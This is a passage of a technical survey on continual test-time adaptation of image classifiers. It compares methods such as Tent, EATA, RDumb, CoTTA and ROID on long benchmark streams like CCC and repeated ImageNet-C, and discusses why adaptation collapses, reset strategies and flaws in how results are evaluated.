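The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The CIN-C column covers ten orders of the corruptions and each CCC column covers nine runs.

| Method | CIN-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| BN adaptation | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
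| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

CoTTA's accuracy was nearly twice the source model's on CIN-C but less than half of it on CCC-Medium, despite a restoration step meant to prevent such a decline. It also scored 20 points below BN adaptation there. Both methods recompute normalization statistics for each batch, so CoTTA would have done far better without updating its weights. Tent, SLR, RPL and CPL also averaged lower accuracy than the source model at every CCC difficulty. Among the methods that update weights, only EATA and RDumb beat the source model at every level.

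Keeping the difficulty constant did not make every score reliable. SLR averaged 22.2 per cent on CCC-Easy with a standard deviation of 18.4 points, so it must have worked in some runs and failed in others.

ETA ranks second on CIN-C but falls to near chance on CCC-Medium, and the length of CCC cannot fully explain the drop. ETA's average accuracy of 1.1 per cent over 7.5 million images amounts to 82,500 correct answers. A model that matched the source model's 17.3 per cent would give that many correct answers in about 477,000 images. In a typical run, then, ETA must have collapsed after fewer images than CIN-C contains, yet it did not collapse on CIN-C. One possible cause is the lack of easy stretches on which a model might recover, but CCC differs from CIN-C in length, difficulty and smoothness at once, so comparing the two benchmarks cannot separate these effects. A long stream does not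 always cause collapse either, since Tent did not collapse on repeated CIFAR-10-C even after 100 million images.

Figures for methods near collapse can also vary widely between implementations. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reran several methods in a shared code base. ETA scored 19.0 per cent on CCC-Medium instead of the original 1.1, slightly above the source model. EATA scored 0.8 per cent on CCC-Hard instead of 8.7, below the source model. But RDumb stayed within about half a point of its original score at every difficulty. This pattern makes sense if small differences in code change when a method collapses. A method that runs at 40 per cent accuracy and then drops to zero will average 1 per cent if it fails almost at once, and 20 per cent if it fails halfway through.

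### A reversal on a vision transformer

With a ViT-B/16 in place of the ResNet-50, EATA looks useful on CIN-C and harmful on CCC.

| Method, ViT-B/16 | CIN-C | CCC-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 40.1 | 42.0 |
| EATA | 44.4 | 38.5 |
| RDumb | 55.3 | 50.2 |

EATA raises this network's accuracy by about four points on CIN-C but lowers it by 3.5 points on CCC-Medium, so a researcher who had run only CIN-C would have missed the loss.

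Strengthening the penalty on moving away from the source weights, an obvious remedy for collapse, can lower accuracy. When Press and colleagues raised the strength from 2,000 to 3,000 and then 4,000, accuracy fell from 38.5 to 27.8 and 16.5 per cent, even though a model that could not move at all would score 42.0 per cent. They do not explain the drop. The updates may have overshot, because a stronger penalty also means larger gradients, which can push the weights past their source values unless the learning rate is reduced.

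EATA did even worse on CCC-Hard, where it fell below the source model on all three transformers tested. On ViT-B/16 it scored 8.6 per cent, against the source model's 22.0. RDumb also fell below the source model on a Swin transformer, scoring 8.0 per cent against 9.3.

### Resetting every 1,000 updates

RDumb runs ETA but resets all the adjustable weights to their source values after every 1,000 updates. At a batch size of 64, that happens every 64,000 images, or about 117 times in a CCC run.

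Press and colleagues chose the interval using the four spare corruptions, not the 15 test corruptions. They repeated the four at severity 5 until the stream was as long as CIN-C, and tried six intervals on every order of the four.

| Updates between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 42.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 46.4 |

Accuracy varies by only 0.7 points across reset intervals from 500 to 2,000 updates, so the exact interval in that range matters little, at least on this stream. Resetting too often lowers accuracy more than resetting somewhat late.

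So crude a method works because ETA learns fast. On the spare corruptions it reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. A reset therefore throws away something that the model can soon relearn. The model does not fall all the way back to the source model's accuracy either, because the batch statistics need no training. Suppose that on CCC-Medium it restarts at BN adaptation's 28 per cent, climbs steadily to 40 over 200 updates and stays there for the other 800. Its average is then 38.8 per cent, only 1.2 points below the peak. (The peak is invented, but RDumb's measured average was 38.9.)

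Resets do more harm on CCC-Hard. Lim and colleagues compared RDumb's accuracy in the ten batches before and after each reset. About 40 per cent of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, while the rest raised it by 4.3. After a drop, the model needed 214 batches on average to recover, more than a fifth of the interval between resets.

EATA's penalty also prevents collapse, but it slows adaptation, and EATA scored two points lower than ETA on CIN-C. Cutting the penalty strength from 2,000 to 100 raised EATA's accuracy on CIN-C to 46.7 per cent, slightly ahead of RDumb, but lowered it on CCC-Hard from 8.7 to 3.8 per cent. No single penalty strength was best on both streams, while RDumb did well on both with the same reset interval.

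The test on the spare corruptions had also favoured a strength of 100, but Press and colleagues went back to 2,000 because it did better on CCC itself. RDumb therefore beat EATA in their main table even though EATA's setting had been confirmed on the test data.

### A two-dimensional model of collapse

Press and colleagues used a model small enough to plot to study how lowering entropy can first improve accuracy and then ruin it. The data are points in a plane from two classes, centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A batch normalisation layer rescales the two coordinates, and a linear layer combines them into one score, whose sign decides the class. They trained this model on clean data, then used Tent to adjust only the normalisation layer's two scales for 60,000 steps.

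The simulated corruption rotates the data by 20 degrees and adds noise, mostly across the direction that separates the classes. When the noise variance in its main direction is 4, Tent reaches scales that give high accuracy and stays near them. When the variance is 25, Tent also reaches these scales, but then moves to others with even lower entropy and much lower accuracy.

A simplified version without the 20-degree turn shows how the entropy can keep falling. Let a be the useful direction, with a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the class and a standard deviation of 0.5, and let b be pure noise with a standard deviation of 5. In the original model the two coordinates mix signal and noise, because the clean data lie at 45 degrees to the axes. With scales γ₁ and γ₂, the score is then proportional to

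(γ₁ + γ₂) a + (γ₁ − γ₂) b

The noise cancels only when the scales are equal. If we take the score to be exactly this expression, applying a sigmoid gives the following probabilities.

| Scales γ₁, γ₂ | Score | Accuracy | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2a | 98% | 0.38 |
| 1.2, 0.8 | 2a + 0.4b | 81% | 0.35 |
| 2, 0 | 2a + 2b | 58% | 0.13 |

Entropy depends only on how far the score is from zero. Strong noise pushes most scores far from zero, so the model becomes confident about nearly every point while guessing almost at random. Accuracy rises at first in the original model because the turn has left the trained scales badly aligned, and the early updates improve them. Nothing in the loss stops the updates at that point.

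The small model also predicts that the adapted weights keep growing, because scaling up every score by the same factor lowers the entropy without changing any decision. Press and colleagues found this growth in all layers of a ResNet-50 that ran on CCC-Medium without resets. The growth became visible only after accuracy had collapsed, so it cannot serve as a warning. They infer that limiting the size of the weights would not be enough to prevent collapse.

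A small model with two scales and a linear classifier can show that collapse is possible, but not how soon a real network will collapse. The result makes stream length alone look less important, because whether the small model collapsed depended on the noise.

### Calibration, corruptions and reset times

CCC's difficulty levels are based on one network, the ResNet-50. Without adaptation, it scores 17.3 per cent on CCC-Medium, while a ResNet-18 scores 12.2 per cent and a ViT-B/16 scores 42.0 per cent. Even on CCC-Hard, the ViT-B/16 scores 22.0 per cent, which is higher than the ResNet-50's score on CCC-Medium. Press and colleagues report that unadapted vision transformers also keep a steady accuracy over a CCC run. Their plots can therefore still be interpreted for other networks, although the level names do not indicate the same difficulty.

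Calibration also makes the test for collapse very lenient on CCC-Hard. Lim and colleagues measured accuracy there at 1.52 per cent for CoTTA and 1.27 per cent for the source model, so CoTTA did not count as collapsed. BN adaptation, which reached 6.8 per cent in the original results, is a more demanding baseline.

CCC combines corruptions, but it draws them from the same 15 functions as ImageNet-C. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* criticises these functions for ignoring the geometry of the scene. For example, they blur the whole image equally, whereas a moving camera would blur distant objects less. Press and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison on CIN-3DCC, which joins 12 depth-aware corruptions into one stream. RDumb again came first with 45.2 per cent, followed by EATA with 43.6 and ETA with 42.7, while Tent's 24.4 was below the source model's 31.5. The ranking at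 the top therefore does not depend on the original 15 functions. But CIN-3DCC has abrupt changes, like CIN-C, and ETA performed well on both, so CIN-3DCC cannot confirm the collapses that appeared only on CCC.

The choice of a fixed reset interval has drawn the most criticism. *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-timescale Continual Test-time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Tong et al., 2026) objects that finding the interval requires outside data, and that an interval tuned for one method may not suit another. The speed at which the corruptions change also matters. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) uses CCC-Medium at all three speeds to compare RDumb with a version that resets when the entropy of the predictions departs sharply from its recent average.

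| Images per step of the path | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 15.8 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| RDumb | 37.4 | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| RDumb++, entropy trigger | 43.1 | 44.3 | 45.2 |

RDumb scores seven points lower on the fastest stream than on the slowest, while the adaptive version scores only two points lower. On the fastest stream, about two complete transitions occur between RDumb's fixed resets. On the slowest, a single transition spans two or three resets, and RDumb does almost as well as the adaptive version.

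The benefit of fixed resets is less clear when corruptions change at irregular times. Lim and colleagues tested one order of corruptions on a variant of CCC in which each corruption lasts for a random time. On the hard level, fixed resets raised ETA's accuracy from 1.8 to 11.9 per cent. They slightly lowered the accuracy of ROID, a method that keeps averaging its weights with those of the source model, from 16.5 to 16.0 per cent. On the regular stream, the same resets had raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6 to 14.0 per cent. The benefit of a fixed reset seems to depend as much on how close the underlying method is to collapse as on the schedule.

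### CCC scores in 2026

Most recent methods with good CCC scores still use resets but choose the moment differently. The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-50.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 | Press and colleagues |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 | Lim and colleagues |
| ROID with RDumb's resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 | Lim and colleagues |
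| ETA with ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 | Lim and colleagues |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 | Lim and colleagues |
| ABR | 51.4 | 43.7 | 12.7 | Wang, Tong and colleagues |

Lim and colleagues' Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR) triggers a reset when the predictions concentrate on unusually few classes. It restores only the layers nearest the output, and more of them when the concentration is worse. A penalty then pulls the weights towards values that were useful before earlier resets. In a smaller experiment, replacing the adaptive timing with a fixed interval of 20,000 updates lowered the average over the three levels from 38.3 to 35.9 per cent, and resetting every layer lowered it to 35.4. The choice of layers therefore matters about as much as the timing.

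ASR's advantage over fixed resets is largest on CCC-Hard. With ROID, the gap is 6.8 points on CCC-Hard, 2.7 on CCC-Medium and 1.7 on CCC-Easy. Lim and colleagues tuned ASR's settings on 5 per cent of a held-out CCC-Hard stream, which is closer to the test data than the spare corruptions used to choose RDumb's reset interval. This may have helped ASR a little, particularly on CCC-Hard.

ABR, by Wang, Tong and colleagues, blends the current weights with the source weights when the model's predictions start to change rapidly from one update to the next. It has the best CCC-Medium score in the table but is far behind ROID with ASR on CCC-Hard. The two come from different code, and ABR builds on EATA instead of ROID, so the table cannot show which reset rule is better.

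Not every recent method improves results on CCC-Hard. *Distilling Image Prototypes for Guided Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) keeps synthetic images in place of the source data and scores 51.2 per cent on CCC-Easy and 40.7 per cent on CCC-Medium. On CCC-Hard it scores 9.4 per cent, about the same as RDumb three years earlier.

RDumb++ does not belong in the table. Mishra reports 44.2 per cent on CCC-Medium for the version with the entropy trigger, which would be the highest score there, but each run had 1 million images instead of 7.5 million. RDumb averaged 41.6 per cent in the same test, 2.7 points more than on the full runs. That difference is slightly larger than RDumb++'s 2.6-point lead over RDumb. Mishra also tried three thresholds for the trigger on CCC-Medium, which gave 42.8, 43.5 and 44.2 per cent, and the reported score matches the highest. RDumb had no such tuning on the test stream.

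Other papers use even shorter streams under the CCC name. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports 50,000 images per run, though it also plots a run of 3,128 batches, which would be about 200,000 images. Its CCC-Hard accuracy for ROID with ASR is 15.4 per cent, nearly seven points below the figure from Lim and colleagues. The paper attributes the gap to small differences between stored and streamed copies of the images, and says that the two agree to within a point on the easier levels. But its table shows larger differences on CCC-Medium, where the same method scores 47.2 per cent, against 42.8 in the earlier paper, and the unadapted ResNet-50 scores 25.7, against 16.9. A network that never changes should not gain nearly nine points from a different copy of the same stream, so the two papers probably used different mixtures of corruptions.

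The two papers even disagree about whether resets help a ViT-B/16 on CCC-Hard.

| Method, ViT-B/16 on CCC-Hard | Lim and colleagues | *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring* |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 14.8 | 13.4 |
| ROID | 14.3 | 24.0 |
| ROID with RDumb's resets | 25.7 | 23.5 |
| ROID with ASR | 28.1 | 16.0 |

Shorter runs may explain the second row, because a method without resets has less time to collapse in 200,000 images than in 7.5 million. They do not explain why ASR does so badly in the second column. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* attributes this to resets towards a poor source model. However, its nine runs vary so much that it estimates gaps of less than about ten points could be due to chance.

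## How the verdict changes with the length of the test

Suppose a method has a constant 10 per cent chance of collapsing during each stretch of 750,000 images. It would appear stable in nine out of ten tests of that length, but only 35 per cent of runs would survive a stream ten times as long. If errors accumulate, the risk rises as the model drifts, so a clean result over N images is even weaker evidence of stability over 10N. A simple check is to run the usual stream many times over without restoring the source weights and record the error in each round.

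### Twenty visits to the same corruptions

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) built such a test in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* because real conditions recur, as when a surveillance camera records under the same lighting every day. They took the correlated streams of Yuan and colleagues, in which neighbouring images often share a class, and repeated the whole sequence of corruptions 20 times. The table gives error rates on ImageNet-C at severity 5.

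| Method | Visit 1 | Visit 3 | Visit 6 | Visit 10 | Visit 12 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| EATA | 60.4 | 65.4 | 84.2 | 96.9 | 98.1 | 99.0 |
| RoTTA | 68.3 | 61.8 | 75.4 | 96.6 | 97.9 | 99.6 |
| TRIBE | 63.6 | 64.9 | 71.7 | 79.8 | 96.5 | 99.9 |
| ROID | 62.7 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| RDumb | 72.2 | 73.2 | 72.8 | 73.0 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
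| PeTTA | 65.3 | 59.8 | 59.6 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 60.2 |

RoTTA improved over the first three visits, so a test of that length would have suggested that it benefits from experience, but by the eighth visit its error was 95.1 per cent. Even when a test is long enough to show a decline, the trend can be a poor guide to later error. TRIBE adds the source model to a teacher and student as a third network. Its error rose by about two points per visit between the fifth and the tenth. At that pace it would have reached 86 per cent on the thirteenth visit, but it reached 99.4 per cent.

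RDumb's error hardly changes, as expected of a method that repeatedly returns to the same starting point. The level of that error is less informative, because Hoang and colleagues describe a reset after every 1,000 images, whereas the original method resets after every 1,000 updates.

On CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA's error rose from 24.6 to 70.3 per cent, passing the source model's 43.5 per cent on the seventh visit. TRIBE's error rose only from 15.3 to 18.0 per cent and was lower on every visit than that of PeTTA, the method Hoang and colleagues propose. TRIBE's decline became clear only when they extended the test to 40 visits.

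Hoang and colleagues define collapse as the point when a model stops predicting some classes that still occur in the data. On its last visit to CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA labelled almost every animal a deer and most vehicles aeroplanes. The definition matters for ROID, which they call stable even though its error on that dataset was much higher than the source model's from the start, staying between 72.4 and 73.1 per cent.

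Averages over all visits can hide such patterns. Lim and colleagues ran one 20-visit test on a stream where the source model scored 3.1 per cent. RoTTA's accuracy rose from 12.5 to 21.9 per cent by the seventh visit, then fell to 13.0 per cent by the twentieth. Its mean of 17.6 per cent doesn't show this rise and fall, and comparing only the first and last visits would miss it too.

### When drift stops and when it continues

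Hoang and colleagues explain the decline with a classifier for two equally common classes on a line, centred at 0 and 2. The classifier keeps a running estimate of each centre, based on the points it assigns to that class. If a share ε of the points it assigns to the first class really belong to the second, the estimated centre of the first class moves towards 2ε.

If ε stays at 0.1, the estimate settles at 0.2 and the damage is limited. But a shifted centre can attract more points from the second class, which raises ε and shifts the centre again. The process ends when ε reaches 0.5 and a single cluster centred at 1 covers all the data. If D is the distance between the true centres and d is the distance from the drifting estimate to the other class's centre, the drift continues as long as

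ε > 1 − d/D

In their simulation, flipping 10 per cent of the correct labels for one class at each step was enough to merge the two clusters.

PeTTA tries to break this loop by measuring how far the average features of each class have moved from their source values. It converts the distance into a score γ between 0 and 1, multiplies the penalty for moving the weights by γ, and multiplies the speed of the teacher's updates by 1 − γ. It also trains the student to match the source model's predictions. On CIFAR-10-C, the mean error over 20 visits was 42.6 per cent without these safeguards, 42.0 with a fixed penalty, 25.4 with prediction matching alone, and 22.8 with the full method. Most of the improvement on this benchmark therefore came from matching the source model's predictions.

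Vray, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *ReservoirTTA*, measure drift by the variance of the weights. They find that this variance grows linearly with time in ETA, but stays bounded with EATA's penalty or when the weights are averaged with those of the source model. A simple random walk shows why this matters when extrapolating from a short test to a long one. If every update adds an independent error with variance s² to a weight, the weight's variance is 1,000s² after 1,000 updates and 10,000s² after 10,000. If every update also moves the weight 1 per cent of the way back to its source value, the variance levels off at about 50s² within a few hundred updates.

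A stable run of several thousand updates is therefore reasonable evidence about longer runs for the second kind of method, at least under the same conditions, but poor evidence for the first kind. Real errors are not independent, however, and a bias towards one class can push the weights in the same direction at every step.

### A separate model for each condition

ReservoirTTA handles returning conditions by keeping several adapted models. It groups incoming images by simple style features, starts a new model when a new group appears, and sends each image to the model for its group. Vray and colleagues consider three kinds of schedule: corruptions in a fixed order, the irregular Continual Dynamic Change, and CCC. In a 20-visit test by Lim and colleagues, the accuracy of a method with ReservoirTTA attached rose from 31.5 per cent on the first visit to 36.6 on the second, then stayed between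 36.9 and 37.6.

The length of such a test is misleading because each model receives only some of the updates. Suppose a reservoir has one model for each of 15 corruptions and sends every image to the right one. Over 20 loops, each model adapts to 20 blocks of images, only a third more than a single model adapts to in one ordinary pass. Spreading the updates is an advantage of the design, but researchers would need a test about 15 times as long to find out whether each model remains stable.

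### A teacher that never changes

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* tests whether averaging the student's weights into the teacher prevents error accumulation or only delays it. It compares this averaged teacher with an "intransigent" one, whose learned weights stay at their source values while the student adapts. The intransigent teacher's batch normalisation statistics still follow each method's usual rule, and the student makes the final predictions.

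In a simplified experiment on ImageNet-C, the student learned only from a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of two altered copies of an image and pushes apart those of different images. After one pass, the standard test length, the student's accuracy was 35.5 per cent with an averaged teacher and 35.4 per cent with a fixed one. Over 20 loops, its mean accuracy was 22.1 per cent with the averaged teacher and 36.9 per cent with the fixed one, a gap of almost 15 points that was not visible after one pass.

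The main experiment applies the change to CoTTA, RoTTA, AdaContrast and PETAL. AdaContrast combines a contrastive loss with pseudo-labels based on similar recent images, and PETAL is a variant of CoTTA that uses Fisher information to choose which weights to restore. The five benchmarks are CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of ImageNet classes), DomainNet-126 (clip art, paintings and sketches for a model trained on photographs) and CCC-Medium. The experiment loops through each of the first four 20 times and through CCC-Medium's 7.5 million images once.

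Each method runs with batch sizes of 64 and 10, mostly with the settings used in tests of ordinary length. The exceptions are that PETAL's learning rate is ten times lower, and that CoTTA and PETAL use one augmented copy of each image instead of 32. The table shows mean accuracy over the whole run at batch size 64.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, 1 loop | CIFAR-10-C, 20 loops | ImageNet-C, 1 loop | ImageNet-C, 20 loops | CCC-Medium |
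|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.5 | 56.5 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| BN adaptation | 79.2 | 79.1 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| AdaContrast | 82.6 | 81.8 | 34.8 | 18.8 | 2.4 |
| AdaContrast, fixed teacher | 82.4 | 85.4 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 23.6 |
| CoTTA | 82.2 | 56.0 | 36.8 | 52.8 | 8.3 |
| CoTTA, fixed teacher | 68.6 | 68.3 | 31.7 | 35.4 | 26.3 |
| RoTTA | 80.9 | 82.3 | 32.4 | 13.2 | 1.1 |
| RoTTA, fixed teacher | 76.7 | 79.7 | 30.6 | 32.9 | 21.7 |
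| PETAL | 76.6 | 56.3 | 32.9 | 36.8 | 13.1 |
| PETAL, fixed teacher | 78.5 | 78.8 | 34.2 | 32.3 | 16.3 |

Combining four methods, five benchmarks and two batch sizes gives 40 long tests. Mean accuracy was at least one point below the source model's in 21 of them with averaged teachers, but in only three with fixed teachers. Those three all used batches of 10.

Preventing collapse achieves little if accuracy is no better than with BN adaptation. On CCC, BN adaptation beat all four fixed-teacher versions at batch size 64. On CIFAR-10-C, it was almost 11 points more accurate than CoTTA with a fixed teacher. At batch size 64, RDumb had the highest average accuracy over the five benchmarks, at 53.3 per cent, compared with 50.4 for AdaContrast with a fixed teacher. At batch size 10, AdaContrast with a fixed teacher averaged 48.8 per cent and RDumb 46.2.

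The same experiments cast doubt on PETTA's stability outside its own tests. Its accuracy on CCC was 13.4 per cent, below the source model's, although Hoang and colleagues had reported 36 per cent. Their run was shorter, at 5.1 million images, but the error showed no upward trend by the end. The difference in length is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, and the two implementations may differ in some way that affects the result.

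### The arithmetic of an averaged teacher

An averaged teacher moves slowly, but it has no permanent link to the source model. Unrolling its update rule over n steps gives

θ′ₙ = αⁿ θ₀ + (1 − α) Σᵢ αⁿ⁻ⁱ θᵢ

where θ₀ is the source model's weights, θᵢ the student's weights after step i, and α the smoothing factor, or momentum. The source model's direct share of the average is αⁿ. If an ImageNet-C loop has 75,000 images, batches of 64 give 1,172 updates per loop.

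| Momentum | 750 updates | 1,172 updates (1 loop) | 23,440 updates (20 loops) | 117,200 updates (100 loops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 47% | 31% | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |
| 0.9999 | 93% | 89% | 10% | 0.001% |

The first column is the length of the original CoTTA test on CIFAR-10-C, with batches of 200. At the end of that test, the source model's direct share of the teacher was still almost half. A method that depends on this anchor could look stable there and fail later. Smaller batches reduce the share faster because they require more updates per pass. With batches of 10 and the same momentum of 0.999, a single pass through ImageNet-C takes 7,500 updates and reduces the share to 0.06 per cent.

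The teacher can still retain some of what it learned from the source data when the direct share is zero. The student starts from the source weights, and if it stays near them, the teacher's average does too. CoTTA also keeps restoring some of the student's weights to their source values. The calculation shows how long one safeguard lasts, but it cannot predict when a model will collapse.

### CoTTA's lead on ImageNet-C

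CoTTA is the hardest method to reconcile with the argument against averaged teachers. Over 20 loops of ImageNet-C with batches of 64, it reached 52.8 per cent accuracy, the highest of any method in the comparison and 17.4 points above its fixed-teacher version. Neither the source model's direct contribution to the teacher, which was effectively zero by then, nor random restoration explains this result. Turning restoration off raised accuracy slightly, to 53.5 per cent. With batches of 10, however, CoTTA reached only 3.8 per cent.

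A longer test might reverse the result, but the published evidence does not show that it would. In the 100-loop experiment mentioned earlier, CoTTA was ahead of its fixed-teacher version over 20 loops and fell behind only later. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* gives the dataset as ImageNet-C in its main text but as CIFAR-10-C in the appendix and the figure's caption. The experiment also used a momentum of 0.9999, whereas the 52.8 per cent score came from a momentum of 0.999.

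Letting the teacher adapt for the first loop and then freezing it gave 45.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-C, almost ten points more than freezing it from the start, so some early adaptation is evidently useful. But on DomainNet-126, the same schedule lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 56.0 to 49.1 per cent, so the end of the first loop is not always the right time to freeze the teacher.

CoTTA's rising rate of negative flips (new errors on images that the source model gets right) gives some reason to expect its accuracy to fall later. The rate stayed level with a fixed teacher. The source model is right on only 18.0 per cent of ImageNet-C images, so the many errors that CoTTA corrects can easily outnumber the new ones. Negative flips can therefore rise before accuracy falls, but a longer run at the same settings is needed to find out whether that happens here.

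The high score may also be due to repeated photographs, since each one appears 300 times over the 20 loops. Press and colleagues note that earlier adaptation methods also improved when they trained on ImageNet-C for more than one pass. On CCC, which rarely repeats an exact image, CoTTA scored only 8.3 per cent. But CCC is also about five times as long, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to memorisation.

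A cleaner test would repeat the corruptions on new photographs in each loop. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would supply 20 loops with separate groups of 2,500. A control run would use the same group in all 20 loops. If CoTTA improved only in the control run, it would be learning the photographs rather than how to handle the corruptions. Collapse does not require repetition, however, since RoTTA fell to nearly zero accuracy on CCC as well as on repeated ImageNet-C.

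### Four findings about Tent on CIFAR-10-C

Published conclusions about Tent's stability on CIFAR-10-C range from no collapse over 100 million images to almost complete failure within three million.

| | Length | Optimiser and learning rate | Batch size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press and colleagues | 100 million images | Not given for CIFAR | Not given for CIFAR | No collapse |
| *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework* | 20 loops, 3 million images | Adam, 0.001 | 64 | Mean accuracy 20.1%; source model 56.5% |
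| Maharana and colleagues | 10 rounds | Not given | Not given | Error can exceed 50% |
| Guha Majumdar and Saha | 256 batches | Adam, 0.001 | Probably 64 | No decline |

The last result is the easiest to reconcile with the others, because its stream seems to have been short. The percentages that Guha Majumdar and Saha report correspond to whole numbers of images at a batch size of 64 but not at 200, which suggests that they used 64. Their stream would then have about 16,400 images, or 11 per cent of one ordinary pass. In the 20-loop study, which used the same optimiser and learning rate, Tent still scored 77.8 per cent over the first full pass, so the two studies agree over the length they both cover.

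After that first pass, the other 19 loops must have averaged about 17 per cent accuracy to produce an overall mean of 20.1. Chance is 10 per cent, so Tent probably failed within the first few loops. Maharana and colleagues state that Tent's error can exceed 50 per cent after ten rounds, which is worse than the source model's 43.5 per cent. This also suggests early failure, but they give neither a table nor settings, so it adds little independent evidence.

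Press and colleagues found no collapse on a stream 33 times as long as the 20-loop one, so the length of their test cannot explain the result. At a batch size of 64, their stream would have involved about 1.6 million updates.

The optimiser is a plausible explanation. For their ImageNet experiments, Press and colleagues used plain gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.00025. SGD moves a weight by the learning rate times the gradient, so a gradient of 0.01 moves it by 0.0000025. Adam rescales each gradient by its recent size, so with a learning rate of 0.001, a steady gradient moves the weight by about 0.001, or 400 times as far. The entropy gradient also shrinks as predictions become confident. This slows SGD, but Adam's rescaling largely offsets it. If Press and colleagues kept their ImageNet settings for CIFAR, Tent may have changed the weights too little to do harm.

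Batch size also matters, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the learning rate. With batches of 10 and a proportionally lower learning rate, Tent averaged 39.0 per cent over the 20 loops. It still collapsed, but less severely than with batches of 64, even though it made 6.4 times as many updates, so the damage does not depend on the number of updates alone.

Different definitions may explain part of the disagreement. Press and colleagues define collapse as accuracy below the source model's, but in the caption for their gradual version of CIFAR-10-C they say only that Tent does not fall to "chance level". By that looser standard, a model with 40 per cent accuracy would count as stable. The definitions probably don't explain all of the disagreement, though, because 17 per cent accuracy over 19 loops is already close to chance.

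The rest remains unexplained, because the source network, learning rate and optimiser of the 100-million-image run are missing. Running both optimisers on the same network and reporting accuracy for every loop would show whether the choice of optimiser is responsible. Tent's collapse on repeated CIFAR-10-C is well supported for Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 64, but the longer run suggests that Tent does not collapse under every setting.

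### Are teacher-student methods stable?

Maharana and colleagues contrast Tent with CoTTA, PETAL and RoTTA, which they describe as stable over many rounds. They attribute this stability to random restoration in CoTTA and PETAL, and to class-balanced sampling in RoTTA. CoTTA's steady scores over ten rounds of the Cityscapes-to-ACDC driving stream support this view. So does RoTTA's mean of 82.3 per cent over 20 loops of CIFAR-10-C with shuffled classes.

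Good results on a short test do not always hold on a longer one. CoTTA and PETAL both had accuracy above 76 per cent on one pass of CIFAR-10-C, but over 20 loops their average accuracy was just below the source model's. These runs used a single altered copy of each image. With 32 copies, both methods were more accurate on this dataset but still collapsed, so the single copy was not the reason. RoTTA's balanced memory should help most when neighbouring images share a class, but Hoang and colleagues saw its error climb to 70.3 per cent in that setting.

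At its default learning rate, CoTTA did worse than the source model on another driving dataset. Over 20 repetitions of a simulated drive from day to night, it averaged 50.9 per cent mIoU, compared with 58.4 for the source model and 60.8 for CoTTA with a fixed teacher.

Maharana and colleagues call for tests over hundreds or thousands of shifts. Twenty loops of 15 corruptions already contain 300 blocks, but on CIFAR-10-C that was too short to show TRIBE's decline clearly.

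## Labels, source data and time that a benchmark may grant

Different learning rates may explain why Tent collapses in some long tests on CIFAR-10-C and not in others. A researcher can try several learning rates and keep the one with the highest accuracy, but a deployed system has no labels to measure it. It may also lack the source data, and new images may arrive before it has finished learning from the old ones. Many papers do not report how much access their methods had to labels and source data, or how much time they had to adapt, so two scores on the same stream may not be comparable.

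### Choosing settings with the test labels

Oracle selection means running a method with several settings and reporting the run with the highest accuracy on the test labels. The method never trains on the labels, but using them to choose the settings still raises its score. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses oracle selection to compare methods fairly. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) objects that it gives too optimistic a picture and can favour methods with more settings to tune.

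A calculation illustrates the second objection. Suppose the accuracy of two methods has the same normal distribution over all possible settings, with a mean of 30 per cent and a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of eight random settings then averages 34.3 per cent, and the best of 16 averages 35.3. A researcher who tries 16 settings for one method and eight for the other will, on average, find the first method one point more accurate, even though the two are equally good.

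Cygert and colleagues tested how well methods perform when no one can use the test labels to choose their settings. They used five datasets, including CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, and batches of ten images. For each method they tried four learning rates and two momentum values, with eight further combinations for SAR and EATA, which have more settings. They then compared several rules for choosing among the runs.

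| Rule | Settings it picks |
|---|---|
| Source accuracy | Those that leave the adapted model most accurate on labelled source images |
| Other dataset | Those that work best on a different labelled benchmark |
| Entropy | Those that give the most confident predictions |
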